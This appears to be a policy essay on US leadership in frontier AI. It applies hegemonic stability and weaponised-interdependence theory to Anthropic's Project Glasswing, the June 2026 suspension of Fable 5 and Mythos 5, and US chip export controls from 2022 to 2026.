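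A leader can still contain a dangerous capability while nobody else has it. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of building working attacks from software flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The UK institute estimated that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on hacking tasks. Containment depended mainly on Anthropic and the US government during those months, but it then depends on everyone who has caught up. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. A lead gives time to prepare as long as nobody steals the model, and Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorized access to Mythos in April.

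Few real cases are as stark as the dike, so Arce and Sandler study a milder version in which the smallest effort counts most but the others count a little. In one example, two countries can each contribute up to two units, and each unit costs its supplier 2. If one country contributes a single unit, each country gets a benefit of 2. A second unit raises that benefit to 3 if the same country supplies it, but to 4 if the other country does. If both contribute fully, each gains 4 after costs. If neither contributes, each gains nothing, and neither can do better by contributing alone. A leader can help by getting the others to contribute together, without supplying everything itself.

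But persuasion is not enough in a variant where additional units bring smaller benefits. Each country gains 4 if both contribute fully, but a country that cuts its contribution to one unit gains 4.5, so the leader has to check on its partners and reward or punish them. To contain AI models, it would have to do this with Chinese developers too, and it has much less influence over them than over its allies.

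Repairing software flaws starts as a best-effort good and becomes closer to a weakest-effort good. One company with an excellent model can find a flaw for everyone, but each user has to install the fix, and a neglected machine gives attackers a way into the network. Arce and Sandler classify protection against computer viruses this way. As the leader's model improves, the result depends more on what everyone else does. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress now depended mainly on how quickly people could verify, disclose and fix flaws, rather than on how quickly they could find them.

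### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the clearest case so far of an American company sharing a frontier capability to benefit others. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, so that organizations that maintain important software could use Mythos Preview to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The twelve launch partners, which included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, all had their headquarters in the United States. About 40 unnamed organizations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

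For almost two months the UK institute was the only known foreign user, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Banks, regulators and governments around the world lobbied for access or for briefings on what Anthropic had found. On June 2 the company announced that it would admit about 150 more organizations. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries gaining access: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. It also listed Samsung, SK Hynix, the payments network Swift, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. BT was the first British company to announce that it had joined, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

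Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements before they could use the model. These criteria are sensible for protecting as many people as possible, but they favor countries that already have large software companies. None of the 14 countries is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

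Mosk tested the effect of access by comparing 13 American members with Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese companies, members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, even though disclosure can show attackers where to look. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the public learned of them, which suggests that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

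Outsiders benefited because they could install the fixes for members' products and because independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, turned more of their attention to outsiders' software. With less left to find in members' software, a researcher who had worked only on that software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. More independent researchers also received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. Still, software from excluded companies didn't get the same systematic search, and Mosk concludes that restricted release made security more unequal between countries.

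The study is limited because Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. But Mosk found no change in those rules around the launch, and a test using a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect, so the rise in disclosures probably reflects access to Mythos. The data don't show whether users installed the fixes.

In August Anthropic found a way to share more of the benefit without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the newer Mythos 5 in the background and show the user only a warning or a proposed fix, so the user can't ask the model to write an attack. The company also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

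### Access at Washington's discretion

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable, the version with extra safeguards, for general use three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to turn off both models for everyone to comply. The company objected that the reported way around Fable's safeguards was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

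Americans regained access to Mythos first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it. Washington lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to users vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

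Close allies could not count on access either. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos on July 1. The Financial Times, however, had reported a month earlier that the EU's cybersecurity agency had received it. The security requirements and the June order may explain the discrepancy. The Commission did have a specialized cybersecurity model from OpenAI. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that partners should help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

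Around the G7 summit in June, American and European officials discussed a scheme for trusted partners, but its terms remained unclear. The June order let the government see the most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners did and help choose those partners. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House didn't plan to publish the detailed framework and that outsiders didn't know whether any foreign government would qualify. In Ikenberry's account, a leading state reassures weaker ones by accepting limits on its own freedom. Secret rules can't provide that reassurance, because governments can't tell what would secure their place or make them lose it.

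### Safety institutes, the international report and the summits

Governments began to build shared institutions for AI safety in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A year later the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Members jointly tested the same models and compared what they found, partly to learn how much the choice of language or method affected the results. The network can exclude countries from membership, but any country can use the methods it publishes.

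The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it more work on national security and foreign competitors. In December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States stayed in the network, and its center still publishes tests of American and Chinese models, including the comparison of hacking ability that Mosk uses.

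The International AI Safety Report is closer to a pure public good. In it, about 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarize what researchers know about the abilities and risks of advanced AI, and anyone can read it for free. The American government backed the first edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, which came out in February 2026 with the support of about 30 countries and international organizations. A report costs much less than a frontier model, so a small group of countries can easily pay for it. But the experts still depend on what American companies choose to reveal about their models.

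At the United Nations, the United States first sponsored shared rules on AI, then opposed new bodies to govern it. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China has offered its own governance proposals.

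The American record at the AI summits is less consistent. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed the declaration, along with China and more than 80 others, but it was voluntary. At the same summit, Kratsios again rejected global governance, and he promoted American AI exports.

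Washington has cooperated on AI to some extent, but it has preferred arrangements that it leads. The European Union and several European governments joined one of these, Pax Silica, in June 2026. It aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach* (2025) lists coordinating export controls with allies among the administration's aims. Such groups can work well for club goods, which need only the members to take part. They are poorly suited to containing dangerous models, because the developers least likely to cooperate are outside them.

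### Who decides, the companies or the government

Critics could object that the US government didn't supply any of Project Glasswing's benefits. Anthropic built the model, chose the partners and paid for much of their use. Organizations that wanted Mythos spent two months lobbying the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic also excluded Chinese-controlled companies under its own policy, which it adopted seven months before the launch. Hegemonic stability theory assumes a government that compares its country's share of the benefits with the cost. A company weighs revenue, reputation and the risk of a disaster, and it has no duty to sustain an international order.

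The events of June 2026 are strong evidence against this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, until an order from the Commerce Department forced him to withdraw it. By August the government had gone further and launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a source who told CNBC that the program would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models.

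But these cases mostly show that the government can stop or delay access. The White House opposed adding 70 organizations to Glasswing in April, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 after consulting the government. The June order describes its framework as voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. So the company decides what to offer within limits set by the government. Foreign countries need both to be willing, which makes the supply less dependable than an emergency loan from a single treasury.

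The government also produces some shared benefits itself. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the June order directs the Treasury and two security agencies to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If that works, foreign users of American software will benefit even if their governments never get access to the models.

### GPS and the early internet

The United States has opened important technologies to the world before. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. The Reagan administration then promised that civilians everywhere could use GPS for free once it was ready.

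Even so, the government deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal to keep an advantage for its armed forces, so civilian readings could be off by about 100 meters. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and in 2007 the United States announced that it would buy future satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, which made his decision harder to reverse. Anthropic's two models resemble the earlier arrangement. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, but its safeguards block much of what would help an attacker, and only approved users get Mythos.

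The internet shows how a technology can be partly open. The US Defense Department paid for the research behind TCP/IP, the rules that let different computer networks exchange data, and researchers published the rules for anyone to use. But a country also needed a connection, and the United States, whose government funded much of the early network, could refuse one. China got its full connection only in 1994. In 1995 Washington handed the role of the main American research network to commercial providers, and in 2016 it gave up its last formal oversight of internet addresses and domain names.

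These precedents are encouraging for standards, test results and software fixes, which cost almost nothing to share once they exist. They are a much weaker guide to chips and model access. Serving another user of a frontier model takes up processors that other customers want, whereas TCP/IP became more valuable to its existing users as others joined. Anthropic and its competitors also have investors who expect a return, while taxpayers funded GPS and the early internet.

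The United States also had far more time with GPS, since seventeen years passed between Reagan's promise and the end of the degraded signal. If Anthropic is right that competitors will match Mythos within a year, Washington has much less time to decide what to share before other countries can get similar abilities elsewhere.

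## Why a leader opens markets and later restricts them

Since 2022 the United States has blocked sales of AI chips to China, drawn up limits for most other countries, dropped those limits, and offered to export complete AI systems. It then allowed some chip sales to China again, before restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The theory that dominant powers favor openness can't by itself explain all these changes. Stephen Krasner's version explains more because it accounts for what the leading government wants and when openness stops providing it.

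### What a government wants from trade

In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) assumed that governments judge openness by its effects on national income, economic growth, political power and social stability. These effects depend on the country's size and level of development.

Trade raises every country's income, but small countries gain proportionally more because they can't make everything efficiently at home. Trade also reduces social stability because foreign competition forces people to change jobs. This effect is smaller in large countries because trade is a smaller part of their economies. Developed countries cope better because skilled workers change jobs more easily than peasants.

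Political power depends on who would lose more if trade stopped. Suppose trade between two countries is worth 10 to each, and one has an economy of 1,000 and the other an economy of 50. Ending that trade would cost the large country 1% of its income and the small one 20%, so the large country can threaten to end it to get what it wants. Krasner took this idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who also counted the cost of moving workers and capital to other uses, which is lower in an advanced economy. Krasner made an exception for oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, whose reserves let them withstand a loss of trade even though their economies are not advanced.

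Growth is the hardest goal to assess. Small countries generally grow faster in an open system. A large, advanced country also benefits at first, because it has no young industries to protect and can sell to the whole world. But in the long run, openness can draw capital abroad and give competitors the knowledge to build their own industries. Krasner thought a very large state could avoid this only by "maintaining its technological lead and continually developing new industries".

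| Goal | Small, developed country | Large, less developed country | Dominant power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Growth | Gain | Possible loss | Gain while its lead grows |
| Political power | Little change | Loss | Gain |
| Social stability | Some loss | Larger loss | Small loss |

A dominant power therefore has the most reason to want an open system while its size and technological lead are increasing. Small countries usually join because they gain so much income and would have little power either way. Medium-sized countries are harder to predict. The leader can attract them with access to its market or military protection, or pressure them by withholding aid.

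Krasner argued that an open trading system is most likely when one country is much larger than the others but all are about equally developed. He thought it somewhat less likely when their development is unequal, because less developed countries have more to fear from openness. By this reasoning, an American lead in AI that left partners far behind could make them less willing to keep their markets open.

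### When the lead stops growing

Krasner gave no formula for when openness stops benefiting the leader, but a simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose the leader's technology advances three steps a year. A rival advances one step on its own and another by buying the leader's products and studying its methods. With open trade, the lead still grows by one step a year, so the leader can earn income from trade and stay ahead.

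Now suppose that the leader slows to one and a half steps a year. With open trade its lead shrinks by half a step a year, but if it stopped sharing, the lead would grow by half a step. Restriction has become the difference between staying ahead and falling behind. (The example ignores any extra effort the rival makes once the leader cuts it off.)

The prediction is that a leader turns to restriction when its lead narrows. This extends Krasner's argument somewhat, because he set out to explain trade in goods, though his warning about competitors also covered openness to capital and technology.

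Krasner also found that governments adjust late. Britain's share of world trade was more than twice that of any other country in 1880 but only 1.2 times the American share in 1913, yet Britain kept to free trade. Openness had enriched exporters and the bankers of the City of London, who resisted any change, and weakened farmers, who would have supported tariffs. Krasner concluded that a leader usually needs an outside shock, such as a war or a depression, before it changes course. So a country whose lead is narrowing might impose no restrictions for years and then impose them suddenly.

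### Controls on chips, 2022 to 2024

For years, American export policy aimed to keep the country a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned this "sliding scale" in September 2022 and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued export controls on China. At a briefing, bureau officials linked the controls to Sullivan's phrase, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

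The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out the controls of October 7. Exporters needed a license to send China the most powerful AI chips, or anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply factories in China that could make advanced chips, which for logic chips meant the 14- and 16-nanometer generations or newer. Officials would normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories. Americans also needed permission to help factories in China make advanced chips.

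Nvidia then sold China slightly slower chips that stayed within the limits. The bureau itself said these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (The Republic of Agora, 2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the rule relied too heavily on how fast chips exchange data with one another, which manufacturers could easily reduce or understate. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China, well beyond the generation at which the controls began to apply.

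In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to many more chips and machines. An expert at CNAS (2023) described the aim as cutting China off from leading-edge chip technology "without unduly constraining American businesses". Rhodium Group's *All In* called the new rules a bet that time and innovation favored the United States. Krasner's condition implies the same bet, since a leader that stops innovating can't stay ahead by withholding old technology.

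In another round in December 2024, the bureau added 140 organizations to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that can receive American technology only under license. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that the same update exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls.

### Limits for the rest of the world

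In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced a limit on how much computing power they could import. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the usual cap at roughly 50,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, with small orders of up to about 1,700 exempt.
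- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely shut out.

The framework also controlled exports of the parameters of some advanced models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce them.

Two months later President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which would offer foreign buyers packages that included chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as medicine or farming. The administration's AI plan offered American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025).

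Krasner treated openness as a single scale from closed to open. US export policy doesn't fit on that scale, because the United States was promoting exports to most of the world while keeping its best chips from China. The policy resembles Washington's Cold War split between allies and the Soviet bloc more than a general retreat from trade.

### Selling to China again

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the Biden administration's export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 but agreed in July to let sales resume. In December Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the government's measure of processing performance. The US government would take a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

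The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Officials now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. A seller has to show that its exports won't delay American orders, and a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of that product's shipments to American customers.

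That same week, however, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote access to chips through cloud services, which the bureau didn't then treat as an export, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the two moves "mixed signals".

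By May 11, 2026, the bureau had approved exports of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) notes that approval does not mean a sale was completed. Nvidia said it made only limited shipments, and by November it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

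The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extended the controls to finished models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* interprets the order as a sign that export controls are expanding to AI systems themselves.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this from November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to such a company's foreign subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out to roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centers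 that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore build a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The new requirement applies to Malaysia even though it promised in 2025 to align with American export controls.

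The bureau threatens further measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion. It also removed the AI Diffusion Framework from the rulebook, 18 months after announcing that it wouldn't enforce the framework.

### Which explanation fits

A narrowing lead is only one possible reason for these decisions. The government might also have been responding to military risk, pressure from companies, or its negotiations with Beijing. The table compares how well each reason explains each decision.

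| Decision | Narrowing lead | Military risk | Company lobbying | Bargaining with Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Extensions, 2023–2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Framework dropped, May 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
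| AI export program, July 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic models cut off, June 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Military risk explains most of the restrictions, and lobbying explains most of the decisions to relax them. The size of the lead explains less than Krasner's theory would suggest.

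The theory that a leader restricts markets when its lead narrows best fits the October 2023 extension of US export controls, which came weeks after Huawei's phone showed that China could make better chips than Washington had expected. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also had to deal with Nvidia's slower chips, and would probably have tightened the rules anyway. The theory fits the original controls less well, because the United States was comfortably ahead in 2022 and Sullivan wanted to enlarge its lead. He did describe a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", so fear of a narrower lead in the future may have been enough to prompt the controls. But a leader can almost always fear decline, which makes this version of the theory hard to refute.

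The events of 2025 are harder to reconcile with the idea that a leader restricts markets as its lead narrows. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. Washington banned exports of the H20 chip to China in April, but by the end of July it had reversed the ban and abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework.

A defender of the theory could reply that the American lead in compute was still wide even as the lead in models narrowed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, projects that the United States will have about seven times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027, even if Washington takes a transactional approach to China. A leader that far ahead can sell older chips and still keep its lead. The January 2026 rule, which limits how powerful the chips can be and how many can be sold, in effect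 brought back the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

The latest argument for restriction concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its successors. Rhodium Group describes a camp, including Anthropic, that believes the United States has a limited time to use its lead in compute before AI can improve itself without human help. If the country that reaches that point first gains a permanent advantage, technology that leaks to a rival does the most damage while the leader is still ahead. A leader would then restrict when its lead was large and growing, which is when Krasner expected it to be most open. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, considered recursive self-improvement a normal step in AI development and wanted to keep China dependent on American chips.

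The bureau has consistently cited military risk as a reason for its restrictions. In 2022 it listed weapons of mass destruction, military planning and surveillance, and in 2026 it added cyberattacks and disinformation. Military risk explains why the strictest controls apply to countries under an arms embargo and why the November rule does not restrict shopping recommendations. It also explains the brief suspension of Anthropic's models after the discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards.

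Concern about military risk doesn't explain why the government approved H200 sales to China. PBS News reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, companies that the Defense Department has linked to the Chinese military. The licenses prohibit military use and require buyers to screen their customers. These conditions reduce the risk but don't explain why the government accepted it, and the 25% fee doesn't make the chips less useful to an army. Military risk is also a weak reason to limit sales to Switzerland or Poland, unless officials thought the chips would end up in China.

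Companies that lobbied against export controls had more success in getting them relaxed than in preventing them. They protested against the AI Diffusion Framework before the administration dropped it, although allied governments did too. Phenomenal World, in an essay critical of American policy, credits the decision to allow H20 chip sales to China again to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's personal lobbying of Trump. Huang argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it more crudely, saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said more mildly that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

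Lobbying can't explain why the government imposed export controls in 2022, 2023 and April 2025 that cost Nvidia sales. Technology companies also don't all want the same thing, since Anthropic favors tighter controls.

The events of November 2026 look more like Krasner's account of late adjustment. Officials had wanted for a year to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Axios cites a New York Times report that Kessler stopped an investigation of the company after Nvidia intervened. Huang then resigned over an affair with a Megaspeed executive, which drew attention to the government's inaction. The Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule the following week, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury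 and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

Like the City of London, an industry that had prospered from exports appears to have delayed restrictions until a shock weakened its influence. But the shock came from a domestic scandal, not a sudden change in the American lead, and without the scandal the rule might have come much later.

Bargaining with Beijing doesn't explain the Biden administration's chip measures of 2022 to 2024, but it explains more under Trump. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that governments used to change export controls for security reasons and never treated them as bargaining chips. The Biden administration refused to negotiate over its chip controls. Under Trump, the H20 decision came during trade talks, and critics saw it as a concession. The H200 announcement came about five weeks after Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping,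 agreed on a truce in which China suspended new restrictions on rare earth minerals.

Bargaining also helps explain why the government didn't enforce its existing rules. Sources told Axios that Lutnick resisted action against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had gone more than a year without adding a company to the Entity List. The department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting.

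The remote-access rule is a harder case. The bureau released it as Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. But if the government had wanted to bargain with the rule, it would presumably have offered to withdraw it. Instead, the rule took effect on the day set for the meeting, and the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List four days later. Bessent did say after the trip that no further restrictions were needed, perhaps to reassure Beijing.

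Krasner's theory allows for bargaining, because it counts the power to threaten a break in trade among the benefits of openness. That power depends on the leader losing less from a break than its partner would. The United States can't be sure it would lose less than China, which refines most of the minerals that American industry needs. This makes China similar to the oil exporters that Krasner treated as an exception. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or a deal.

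## How dependence on a leader's technology gives it power and drives others away

Krasner judged a country's political power by asking who would lose more if trade between two countries stopped. That works for pairs of countries, but it leaves out the power a government has when it controls the few intermediaries that companies everywhere do business through. Such a government can hurt countries it barely trades with.

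### Hubs that let a state watch or exclude

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks for money and information tend to concentrate around a few hubs, although they look decentralized. New users join the system that most others already use because it is the most useful. A competitor with a better product then has to persuade a great many users to switch at the same time. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments later use them to gain power over those who depend on them.

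Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system from the New York bank now called Citibank. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, becoming a much bigger hub than the one the banks had wanted to avoid.

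Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. In the "panopticon effect", it reads what passes through the hub, as the United States did with SWIFT records after September 11, 2001, to trace terrorists' money. In the "chokepoint effect", it shuts others out. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT expelled as many as 30 Iranian banks. Without this influence over SWIFT, Western governments could have closed only their own markets, and Iran could have turned to other financial partners.

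To do this, a state needs both legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. The United States had both in finance. On the internet it could read a lot of traffic, but it had few legal ways to make American companies cut other countries off. Successive administrations also thought an open internet served American interests.

Closed frontier models now meet both conditions. American companies run them, and the order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that export control law can apply to them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that legal commentators considered the order the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Until then, American officials had not generally counted a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. Surveillance is also possible, because users' requests pass through the developer's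 servers.

Control over chips gives a government power that works more slowly than control over closed AI models. A processor in a Warsaw data center keeps working after Washington bans further sales, so the ban hurts gradually, as the processor ages and competitors buy newer ones. A company that runs a closed model can cut off a user in minutes. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, however, the developer has no central point from which to cut off access.

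Farrell and Newman expected that governments exploiting hubs would drive others away from those hubs. They noted that Beijing appeared to rethink its whole reliance on foreign chips after Washington barred the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from buying American components in 2018. But they thought losing allies would damage American power more than losing rivals, because Europeans already controlled some hubs and could build others. In 2019 this was mostly a forecast, and they could cite angry speeches and early plans for separate payment systems but few actual departures.

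### Comply or lose access

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the argument into a mathematical model with one dominant power and many other countries. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own companies. It can't change them later, because nobody can build a new payment system in the middle of a crisis.
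2. The dominant power makes each foreign company a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The company must do something costly, such as make a payment or use less of a domestic product, or it will lose every input that the dominant power controls.
3. The companies accept or refuse, and then produce with whatever inputs they still have.

A company accepts the dominant power's demands if *V* − *T* is at least as large as *V*°, where *V* is its profit with access, *T* is the cost of the demands and *V*° is its profit without access. A company that would earn 100 with American inputs and 70 without them will accept demands that cost it up to 30, and this gap measures the dominant power's hold over it. In the model, the dominant power always demands the full 30, so the company earns 70 whether it accepts or refuses.

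The dominant power therefore wants to widen the gap. It can improve its own products, sell them so cheaply that foreign competitors never grow, or get customers to drop other suppliers. Something like the last happened with G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. In late 2023 it said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides, and a few months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

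The company's own government wants to raise the 70. It has no reason to care about the 100, because the company won't get to keep the 100. Clayton and colleagues call measures meant to raise the 70 anti-coercion policy.

### Why self-protection is expensive

Economies of scale create both the benefits of a shared system and the dependence on it. Suppose ten countries use the dominant power's payment network, and each gets a benefit of 1 for every member, for a total of 10. Each also has a small domestic system worth 4. A country that loses access to the network loses 6, so the dominant power can demand 6 from each country, leaving it with 4.

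Now suppose one government bans the foreign network. All its banks move to the domestic system, which improves with more users and becomes worth 5. That is more than the 4 the country kept under the foreign network, so the ban makes sense. But the other nine governments can make the same calculation. If they all ban the network, the total benefit falls from 100 to 50, and the dominant power loses the 60 it was collecting.

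Each departure also makes the network less useful to the members that remain. After three have left, it is worth 7 to each of the others, so they have less to lose by leaving. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

The ten governments had good reason to act as they did, since each has 5 instead of the 4 it would have kept by submitting. They are worse off only compared with a world in which nobody could coerce them, where each would have kept 10. In their simplest model, Clayton and colleagues prove that such a world would be better than complete fragmentation. In their more general model, countries usually fragment only partly, and a world without coercion can be better or worse than that. A dominant power takes a share of the gains, but it also gets countries to use a shared system more fully than they would if each considered only its own benefit, which is close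 to the original case for hegemonic stability.

Nvidia's position in AI resembles the payment network's, because programmers write for the chips that most customers have. A country that replaces a chip may also have to rewrite software and retrain engineers (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). But two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The model has only one dominant power, while in AI China is a second possible supplier. It also assumes that targets can't threaten back, but the United States needs Dutch machines and Chinese minerals.

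### The last tenth of a market

The size of the gap depends on how easily a company can replace what it loses. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *e*. If *e* is 3, when a supplier's price rises 1% relative to its competitors' prices, its sales fall about 3% relative to theirs.

In the standard formula, each supplier adds to a sum in proportion to its share of the company's spending. If a supplier with share *s* disappears, 1 − *s* of the sum remains, and the cost of the input is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−1/(*e* − 1)). With *e* = 3, the exponent is −1/2, so losing a supplier that received half of the company's spending multiplies the cost by 1/√0.5, or about 1.4.

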